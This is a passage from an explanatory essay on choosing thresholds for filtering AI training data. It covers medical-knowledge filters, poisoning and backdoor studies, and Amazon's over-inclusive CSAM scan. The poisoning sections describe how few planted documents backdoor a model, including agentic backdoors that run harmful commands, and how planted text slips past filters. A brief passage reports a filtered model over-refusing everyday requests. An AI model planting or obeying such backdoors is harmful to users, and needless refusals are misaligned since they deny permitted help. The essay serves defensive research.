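Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. With the blank markers, the slowdown for their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, was more than 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

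Computing rises roughly with the square of a model's size when developers also give larger models more text, so these ratios correspond to smaller differences in model size. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million weights, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the series. Other tests support the general result. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, while their scores in subjects outside medicine and biology didn't noticeably fall.

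Filtering by token also made the model easier to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model with blank markers refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered everyday requests. The model trained without the medical documents refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

Removing individual tokens makes the knowledge harder to restore, but only slightly in absolute terms. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion weights and measured how much medical text each filtered model would need to train on to match the unfiltered one. They also tested a method that goes beyond filtering by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

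| Method, in the largest model | Medical text needed to undo it | Increase in loss on medical questions | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Removing tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject | 2.09 million tokens | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo, but undoing it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. This is also a fairly easy target, because the filter counts as undone once the model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does, even if it answers medical questions less well. Even after training on much more medical text, the suppressed model was worse at medical questions than the model with only document filtering.

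### Label errors and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford also measured the effect of label errors by randomly reversing some decisions of their best classifier, which disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, but once the labels were poor, further errors made little difference.

One would expect that pattern if many documents teach the same thing. Suppose 50 documents explain a dangerous technique, and a model needs three of them to learn it. A filter that catches half leaves 25, and one that catches 90% leaves five, so the model learns the technique in both cases. Only a filter that catches at least 96% leaves too few. Missing one more document does no additional harm if the filter is poor, but it can undo all the benefit of a nearly perfect filter. This is one of the cases in which harms don't add up as the formula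 for M assumes.

A developer can get high recall from a weak classifier by lowering its threshold. Suppose a classifier removes 80% of medical text and 10% of other text at its usual threshold, but 99% and 60% at a lower one. The lower threshold reduces the remaining medical text from 20% to 1%, a factor of 20, and the remaining other text from 90% to 40%, a factor of just over two. A larger model can learn more from each remaining document, so it may recover most of its general ability from 40% of the other text and still learn little medicine from 1% of the medical text.

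Rathi and Radford found this effect in models of up to 521 million weights by varying the share of tokens that the filter removed. Removing more tokens gave a better combination of low medical ability and high general ability if the model was large enough. At any one size, though, models trained on more strictly filtered data were worse at everything. A developer who lowers the threshold therefore has to train a larger model to reach the same general ability, and K should include that extra computing.

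A larger model might also learn more from the dangerous text that a filter misses. Filtering became more effective as models grew in all of Rathi and Radford's tests, but they warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from a few examples. Their largest model is far smaller than the models that companies now release, so the tests can't rule this out.

### When a wrong removal loses little

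Wrong removals do little harm when other documents contain the same information. If 50 documents state a fact about the French Revolution and a filter removes 8% of them at random, 46 remain, and the model still learns the fact. The model loses much less than the full value of each removed document, so K is far smaller than we would estimate by counting false positives.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result with a filter for a different subject. It tested whether text about AI affects how models behave. Its word filter was designed to miss as little as possible, so it flagged 9.3% of the main training text. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with others from the same collection, and the models had comparable scores on tests of ability. The researchers still consider such a crude filter unsuitable for real products.

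The losses are larger in subjects close to the dangerous one, because the filter doesn't remove documents at random. If 45 of 50 documents about a vaccine technique contain terms from the word list, only five remain. The documents removed in *Deep Ignorance* include papers on hepatitis B and lung transplant rejection. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filters mainly harmed chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, removing either documents or tokens increased the loss on biology questions about a third as much as on medical questions, and on general questions by at most 0.12.

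This damage can be hard to see in a general test. If biology makes up 5% of the questions and a filter lowers the model's biology score by 20 points, the overall score falls by only one point, which a developer might dismiss as noise. A developer choosing a threshold therefore needs a separate test of the neighboring science, with questions that the model's users ask.

Even random removals may matter more as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested five filters that developers use to remove low-quality web pages. They trained models either on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, or on what remained of the sample after one of the filters. Most of the filters improved the small models. Models with at least 330 million weights did better when trained on the unfiltered sample, but only after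 several passes through it. Large models even benefited from additional web pages with the words in random order, possibly because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

This is evidence that a large model can still learn something from text that looks worthless, so K isn't zero. But the filters in that study kept only 2% to 50% of the text, whereas the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* kept more than 90% of documents. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl unfiltered would become the better choice only at about 10^30 computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Until then, developers have more text than they can use well, and can replace what a safety filter removes. The web text in *Deep Ignorance* came from a collection that contains only about 1% of Common Crawl, so the safety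 filter discarded far less than the quality filters before it.

Their results also don't show that dangerous documents are safe to keep. They measured how well models predict ordinary text, and a document about weapons can improve that score while making the model more dangerous. If large models can learn from scrambled pages, they may also learn from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, which would raise M as well as K.

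### Filtering for behavior instead of knowledge

Maini and colleagues also set their filter for high recall, but they wanted to change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Their categories of harm include harassment, fraud and violence. Two classifiers rate each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the filter uses the higher rating. If each classifier independently missed 10% of harmful documents, both would miss only 1%. If each also wrongly flagged 5% of harmless documents, the filter would wrongly flag almost 10%. Using both classifiers is worthwhile when wrong removals do little harm, but it helps less if both miss the same documents, as the chat monitors in Karne's test often did.

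Strict filtering did harm the model's behavior. Maini and colleagues trained one model only on documents rated 0. They then trained it to refuse harmful requests, and finally trained it on ordinary mathematics problems. Attacks on it succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on all the text. The researchers think the model hadn't learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never encountered any.

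In one study, rewriting harmful documents worked better than discarding them. Adding versions that explained the dangers or historical background cut the attack success rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and texts explaining why certain acts are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. Rewriting also lowers K, because the model can still learn the harmless facts in a document that the filter wrongly flagged.

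O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked in their experiment but not in this one. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing them prevents the model from learning it. Insults and a willingness to help with a crime don't require rare facts, so a model can learn them from ordinary text. If they are right, a low threshold suits a filter for weapons research much better than one for rudeness, even though the model retains what it learns from both kinds of document for equally long.

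## How many poisoned documents a training filter can miss

The formula for M assumes that the harms from separate misses add up. Documents that an attacker plants in training data can break this assumption, because a small number may have no effect while a few hundred change how the model behaves.

Planting such documents is called data poisoning, and attackers often do it to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose. Ordinary safety tests rarely contain the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

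### About 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share would soon require an unrealistic number of poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times.

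The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says this behavior is easy to measure while a model is still training. Many behaviors that are more harmful appear only after further training. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse.

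The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked in every model with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a share 22 times smaller had a similar effect. Anthropic's charts show that the two largest models behaved normally until they had been trained on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, then changed quickly. This backdoor therefore probably needs between 100 and 250 documents, but the researchers tested no amounts in that range.

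The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples were needed to make Llama-3.1-8B obey harmful requests when a trigger was present.

### What later training removes

Training on clean data after the poisoning can weaken a backdoor, which shortens T in the formula for M. Souly and colleagues gave the existing 6.9-billion-weight model Pythia a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. Further training on clean web text slowly reduced the backdoor's success rate, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed with clean ones.

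Targeted training worked much better. After about 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost never worked in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples corrected exactly the behavior the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not have examples that match it so well.

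Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether backdoors survive the full safety training that companies use. They also tested only a few simple behaviors, and a more complex one might need more documents. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models.

### The recall a filter needs

If attackers plant N documents and the backdoor needs k of them, a filter needs a recall above 1 − k/N to block it. The table gives this threshold for k = 250, along with the recall that would leave at most 100 documents, the largest number that failed to produce a backdoor in the test.

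| Documents planted | Recall to leave fewer than 250 | Recall to leave 100 at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Above 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | Above 99.75% | 99.9% |

A filter with 99% recall misses ten of 1,000 planted documents, far too few for this backdoor to work. If attackers plant 100,000, the same filter misses 1,000, four times as many as the backdoor needs. For this kind of attack, the developer therefore needs to limit the number of poisoned documents that remain, rather than the percentage, and has to guess how many the attackers planted.

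These figures are also averages. A filter with an independent 25% chance of missing each of 1,000 poisoned documents will miss 250 or more about half the time. For a 99% chance of missing fewer than 250, its recall must be about 78%. If the poisoned documents resemble each other, the misses won't be independent, and the filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none.

### Documents written to pass the filter

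Developers measure a filter's recall on harmful documents they already have. An attacker can write different ones and, if the filter is public, check that they pass before posting them. Anthropic argues that poisoning still somewhat favors defenders, because they can inspect the documents after the attacker has chosen them. That advantage is largest before training, since improving the filter can't undo what a finished model has already learned.

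Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text gets through a real data pipeline. They added simulated comments to copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters for the open Dolma 3 dataset, which remove pages that are badly formatted, not in English or of low quality. Only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed.

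The filters removed 94.5% of pages with planted text, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of page with ordinary comments, so they hardly distinguished planted text from the rest. At that rate, they would still leave 5,500 of 100,000 planted pages.

A filter designed to find poison can also miss it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defenses against a form of poisoning in fine-tuning data. None reliably removed the poison, even when the filter was a language model with a full description of the attack.

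A developer can limit the number of copies of a poisoned document by removing duplicates, without having to recognize the document as harmful. If an attacker posts one document 1,000 times, the developer keeps a single copy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that compares documents within and across sources and is designed for recall and speed, even if it produces some false positives. K is usually small here because the developer keeps another document with nearly the same content. But attackers can vary their text. In the test by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because the planted comments were on otherwise different pages.

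Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but they haven't tested this. A developer could go further and cap the number of documents from each source. With a cap of ten, an attacker who controls eight sources could get at most 80 documents into the training data, whatever the filter's recall. A cap on each website would do little against comments spread over thousands of sites. The developer would also have to exempt large, useful sources such as Wikipedia, where a bad edit can enter a snapshot.

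### Larger models and more harmful behavior

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behavior, and later studies found different numbers for other behaviors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights to work as agents. Their backdoor made an agent run a harmful command, and it had to survive clean training in instruction following, safety and tool use.

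With 250 documents, the backdoor never worked. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4% of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked. Each result comes from a single training run. If fewer than 2,500 documents were harmless, a filter would need to catch 97.5% of 100,000 poisoned documents instead of 99.75%. But even a 1.4% success rate may be unacceptable when each success lets an attacker run programs on a user's computer.

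Larger models were also more vulnerable. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, one version of the attack worked on 13% of prompts in the smallest model and 93% in the largest. A number of poisoned documents that is harmless to a model with 4 billion weights may therefore be enough to compromise a much larger one. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall".

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, looked for the point at which a backdoor takes hold during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They counted a backdoor as having taken hold if it worked at least 90% of the time. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but it often happened with about 1,000 or more. Near that point the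 result depended on chance, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples.

No published study appears to have trained a model with more than 13 billion weights from scratch on poisoned data. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested backdoors in models of up to 70 billion weights and found no steady trend with model size. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked well at 70 billion weights but mostly failed at 8 billion. Another, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, worked at 8 and 12 billion but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

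### When the share matters more than the count

Unsafe images in an image generator's training data have a more gradual effect. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on seven datasets with four different shares of unsafe images, such as violence or nudity. They then generated 10,000 images with each trained version, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe results.

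| Training images | Unsafe training images | Share unsafe | Generated images that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of 8 million and 26.2% in one of 1 million, so the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so each image in the smaller dataset also appeared about eight times as often. To check whether this repetition explained the difference, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model, with 0.6% unsafe images, for twice as long. Its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

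With ordinary prompts, only about 1% of the generated images were unsafe, whatever the training data contained. The harm from what a filter misses therefore depends on how many users try to get unsafe images.

Backdoors may depend on the number of poisoned documents because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model a different response to it. Ordinary images compete with unsafe ones because both teach the model how to draw people and scenes. Draganov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their poisoning changed a model's general preferences, which ordinary text also influences, and it worked equally well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 and 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40% of the data.

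### Three curves for harm

M is the harm from one more missed document. On a graph of total harm against the number of missed documents, M is the slope of the curve.

If harm is proportional to the number of misses, M is the same for every document, and the cost rule gives one threshold however many harmful documents there are. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied a gradual kind of damage, the loss of general language ability when part of the training text is corrupted. This damage followed a power law, which means that halving the corrupted share reduces the damage by the same factor at any starting level. The damage is proportional to the corrupted share only if the law's exponent is 1, but there is no sudden jump whatever the exponent.

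As a filter misses more poisoned documents, the harm from a backdoor barely increases at first, then rises steeply and levels off. Suppose a filter misses 400 of 1,000 planted documents, and the backdoor needs 250. Lowering the threshold one step leaves 300, and lowering it another step leaves 200. The first step removes more good documents without preventing any harm, but the second stops the attack. A developer who tests one step at a time might give up after the first because it didn't reduce the harm.

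In practice the developer doesn't know how many documents the attackers planted. Suppose any number up to 10,000 is equally likely.

| Recall | Chance that 250 or more remain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.5% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 97.5% | Almost 0% |

Raising recall from 95% to 97.5% reduces the risk slightly more than raising it from zero to 95%. A low threshold can therefore be worthwhile even if a moderate one isn't, provided the classifier can reach such high recall without removing too much good text.

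When harm levels off as the amount of bad data grows, the first bad examples add the most harm. In the datasets of about 8 million images, reducing the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by only 0.2 points for each percentage point removed. The reduction per point removed was 1.3 points between 5% and 1.2%, and 3.3 between 1.2% and zero. The extra unsafe images in the 5% and 9.6% datasets were repeated copies, so new images might have had a larger effect.

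Graf and colleagues found a similar curve when they planted text favoring one company over a competitor. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the model preferred that company more often by 11.2 points when the planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, 18.7 points at 0.01% and 19.0 points at 0.1%. A filter with 90% recall would cut the share from 0.1% to 0.01% and have almost no effect on the preference, while one with 99% recall would cut it to 0.001% and remove about two-fifths of the increase. Later training on clean instructions reduced the increase to 2 or 3 points at all three levels. Label errors in filters for dangerous knowledge also do most of their damage when the filter is nearly perfect.

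With this kind of curve, M is small while the data contains many harmful items and grows as the filter removes them. Lowering the threshold slightly may achieve little in heavily contaminated data, but lowering it a lot can be worthwhile if wrong removals do little harm. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering caused no measurable loss of image quality, so K seems to be small in their case.

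But no threshold could have brought their model's unsafe output to zero. Even after they removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the generated images were unsafe. They think the model can combine harmless things it has learned into an unsafe picture. Filtering the training data can't prevent that, so the developer also has to check prompts or the finished images. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful command no matter how many poisoned documents the training filter missed.

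## Amazon's scan of training data for child abuse images

A very low threshold can suit a training filter if missing an item does severe harm and removing a harmless one loses little. In 2025 Amazon used such a threshold to scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in public web data it had collected to train AI models. It removed everything the scan flagged and reported every flag to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that passes such reports to the police. More than 99% of the flags were wrong, which was probably acceptable for removing images but not for reporting them.

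### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Developers had a recent reason to be cautious. The nonprofit LAION had published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, and developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching the list in September 2023 after a tip that keywords in the image descriptions suggested some were child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

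Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared the images with fingerprints of known CSAM and used classifiers to look for new material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that he found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008. Thiel thought these images probably had some influence on the models trained on them, although a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. He was also concerned that repeated copies of an image reinforce what a model learns about a particular victim.

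LAION withdrew the list in December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. Models trained on the list remained available for longer. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed easily available until the company Runway removed it in August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report.

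That month LAION (2024) released a cleaned list. It had compared its images with about 16 million fingerprints from child protection organizations and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. LAION had already computed fingerprints of its own images in 2023 to guard against the tampering that Carlini and colleagues described.

LAION then removed about 65 million more entries that had suspicious keywords and a score above 0.95 from a classifier for unsafe images. That is about 29,000 entries for each known link, but only 1.1% of the list. Because the removed entries include harmless ones, anyone with the old list can compare it with the new one and delete whatever is missing, but can't tell which few of the millions of missing links led to CSAM.

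### Exact and near matches

A hash is a fingerprint of an image. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone resizes or re-saves the picture, so it misses altered copies, but a match is almost certainly correct. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is similar for pictures that look alike, and the software counts two pictures as a match if the distance between their hashes is below a limit.

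Suppose altered copies of a picture differ from the original by up to 30 points, and unrelated pictures rarely differ by less than 40. A limit of 10 catches only the lightly altered copies, while a limit of 50 catches all the altered copies but also matches some unrelated pictures. Raising the limit increases both recall and false positives, as lowering a classifier's threshold does.

Even very rare chance matches add up in a large scan. If Amazon compared two billion images with ten million fingerprints, it made 20 quadrillion comparisons. One chance match in every 18 billion comparisons would produce about 1.1 million false positives.

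Errors in the database are a less likely cause. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. Matching against a list of known images also can't identify new abuse images, however loose the match is.

### Removing 250 harmless items for each real one

Amazon scanned billions of public items in 2025 and flagged 1,098,047 images and videos. In January 2026 a Bloomberg story, republished by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*, revealed that Amazon's many reports to NCMEC came from scanning training data. A spokesperson said Amazon had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives.

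Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for details in April. Amazon (2026) replied on April 22 that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the items as CSAM and judged the other 99.60% to be false positives. Amazon had retracted those 1,093,671 reports.

That is about 250 false positives for each real image, or a precision of 0.4%. The scan still judged nearly every item correctly. If it covered two billion items, it wrongly flagged about 0.05% of them, but confirmed images made up about one in 460,000.

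Under the cost rule, removing everything the scan flagged was worthwhile on average if one missed image does more harm than 250 wrongful removals. That seems likely. Another picture from the web can easily replace one removed by mistake, and Amazon removed only about one item in 1,800 if there were two billion items in total. A missed image adds to harm that already lasts a long time. NCMEC cites images of one child that have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files companies submit.

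An average of 250 false positives per real image doesn't show that the loosest matches were worth removing. Suppose a stricter limit would have flagged 10,000 items, including 4,000 of the 4,376 real images. The looser limit then added 376 real images and about 1,088,000 false positives, or nearly 2,900 for each real one. Removing them all would be right only if missing a real image were more than about 2,900 times as bad as wrongly removing an item. Amazon could calculate the true figure from how closely each confirmed image matched its database entry, but it didn't include this in its reply to Grassley.

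Amazon also didn't tell Grassley what the wrongly flagged items showed. Removing them would have little effect on a model if they were a random mixture, but if most were ordinary family photographs or medical pictures of children, the model might become worse at those subjects, just as filtering out weapons research can weaken a model's knowledge of biology.

### Reports that nobody could use

A wrong report takes up other people's time, whereas a wrong removal affects Amazon's own training data. At one minute each, checking all the false reports would take a person about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work.

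The real reports were no more useful than the false ones. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline for reports of child exploitation, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC therefore couldn't trace it or get it taken down. NCMEC concluded that police could act on none of the 1.1 million reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user.

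Amazon says in its defense, in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the necessary information. It used a separate channel so that they wouldn't make its other reports less effective. The channel may have saved investigators much of the nine years' work, since they could recognize the reports and set them aside.

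But that defense also undermines the reason for sending the reports. If a correct report doesn't help anyone find a victim, an offender or a web page, not sending it does no harm. That makes M zero for the decision to report and the threshold K/(K + M) equal to 1, so even a near-certain match isn't worth reporting. Adding the image's web address would do more good than making the match more accurate, because NCMEC could ask the site's host to remove the image. In 2025, hosts took an average of 2.6 days to remove an image or video after NCMEC notified them.

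Other companies sent far fewer reports. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had scanned training data and reported possible CSAM. Anthropic had scanned its data but reported none, and Meta did not comment on whether it had found any. McNulty said the other companies' volumes were very small and their reports were detailed enough to pass on to the police. NCMEC's 2025 totals include over 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data besides Amazon's. That is about 1% of Amazon's original number but nearly three times the 4,376 images that Amazon confirmed. NCMEC doesn't say how many of the 12,000 were correct.

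### What the law requires

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires a company to report an apparent offense involving CSAM to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. An unreviewed loose match with a 99.6% chance of being wrong seems to fall well short of knowledge. The law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, also leaves the contents of a report to the company's "sole discretion", so Amazon could meet its duty with a report that contained almost nothing.

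Shelby Grossman, a Stanford researcher quoted by KTVZ, explains that a company can be fined if it knew about CSAM and didn't report it, and this encourages companies to report borderline content. False alarms frustrate the police, but companies don't pay for the police time spent on them.

Suppose a wrong report takes 0.01 units of the company's effort and 100 units of investigators' effort, and failing to report a real image does 900 units of harm. A company that counts only its own effort but fears a fine equivalent to 900 units would report anything with more than about a 0.001% chance of being real. If it also counts the investigators' effort, the threshold rises to 10%. K therefore has to include the burden a false positive puts on other people, and M has to include the harm a miss does to them.

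### False positives in public statistics

Amazon's reports also misled people who never handled them. Companies report to NCMEC on a form with a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The New York Times reported the increase that July under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet.

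After Bloomberg's story, Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports were about AI-generated images. The scan looked for known photographs and videos of real victims. If its error rate was the same all year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 items were CSAM of any kind. A press release for a US Senate bill had cited the Times article as evidence of a rapid rise in AI-generated material.

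Pfefferkorn blames both organizations: Amazon because it could have explained its loose threshold from the start, and NCMEC because it had known for at least a year that companies used the checkbox for different things. NCMEC replied that it was updating its systems, but that companies decide how much detail to provide. NCMEC had learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

Pfefferkorn may have overcorrected in January by concluding that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in 2025. Excluding Amazon's 1.1 million leaves about 400,000, roughly six times the total for 2024. More than 182,000 of these 400,000 reports involve people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to. Many of the rest contain too little detail to show how anyone used AI, so the size of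 the real increase is still uncertain.

### A threshold for each action

Amazon used one threshold for two decisions with very different consequences. The table shows how far apart the right thresholds could be. Its harm values are invented, with the loss of one harmless training image counted as 1, and it assumes that reports include a source.

| Action | Cost if the image is harmless | Harm avoided if it is CSAM | Take the action above |
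|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the training data | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Have an employee check it before reporting | 2 | 898 | 0.22% |
| Report it without a check | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The average flagged item had a 0.4% chance of being CSAM. Under these assumptions, Amazon should remove it and have someone check it, but report it only if the check confirms the match. For an item with a 0.15% chance, removal alone is enough. As a second filter, the human check protects NCMEC from false positives while doubtful images stay out of the training data.

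Amazon already had people verify flags in its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, which looks for hash matches in customers' uploads and reported 21,437 images in 2025. Checking 1.1 million flags is a much larger job. At one minute per flag, employees would spend about four hours for every real image they found. Amazon reviewed the flags anyway, after sending the reports.

In 2026 Amazon began having people review matches from the public web before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Its reports now include the image file and its web address. Amazon also gave NCMEC the addresses it could find for the 4,376 confirmed items. NCMEC told Grassley in August that Amazon and the seven other companies he had questioned had significantly improved their reporting.

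Amazon has also added filters that it says substantially reduce false positives. The training data is as well protected as before if the filters only affect which images Amazon reports. But if they also affect which images it removes, some altered copies that the old scan would have caught may now reach a model. Amazon has not published an estimate of how many actual abuse images the scan misses, with or without the filters.
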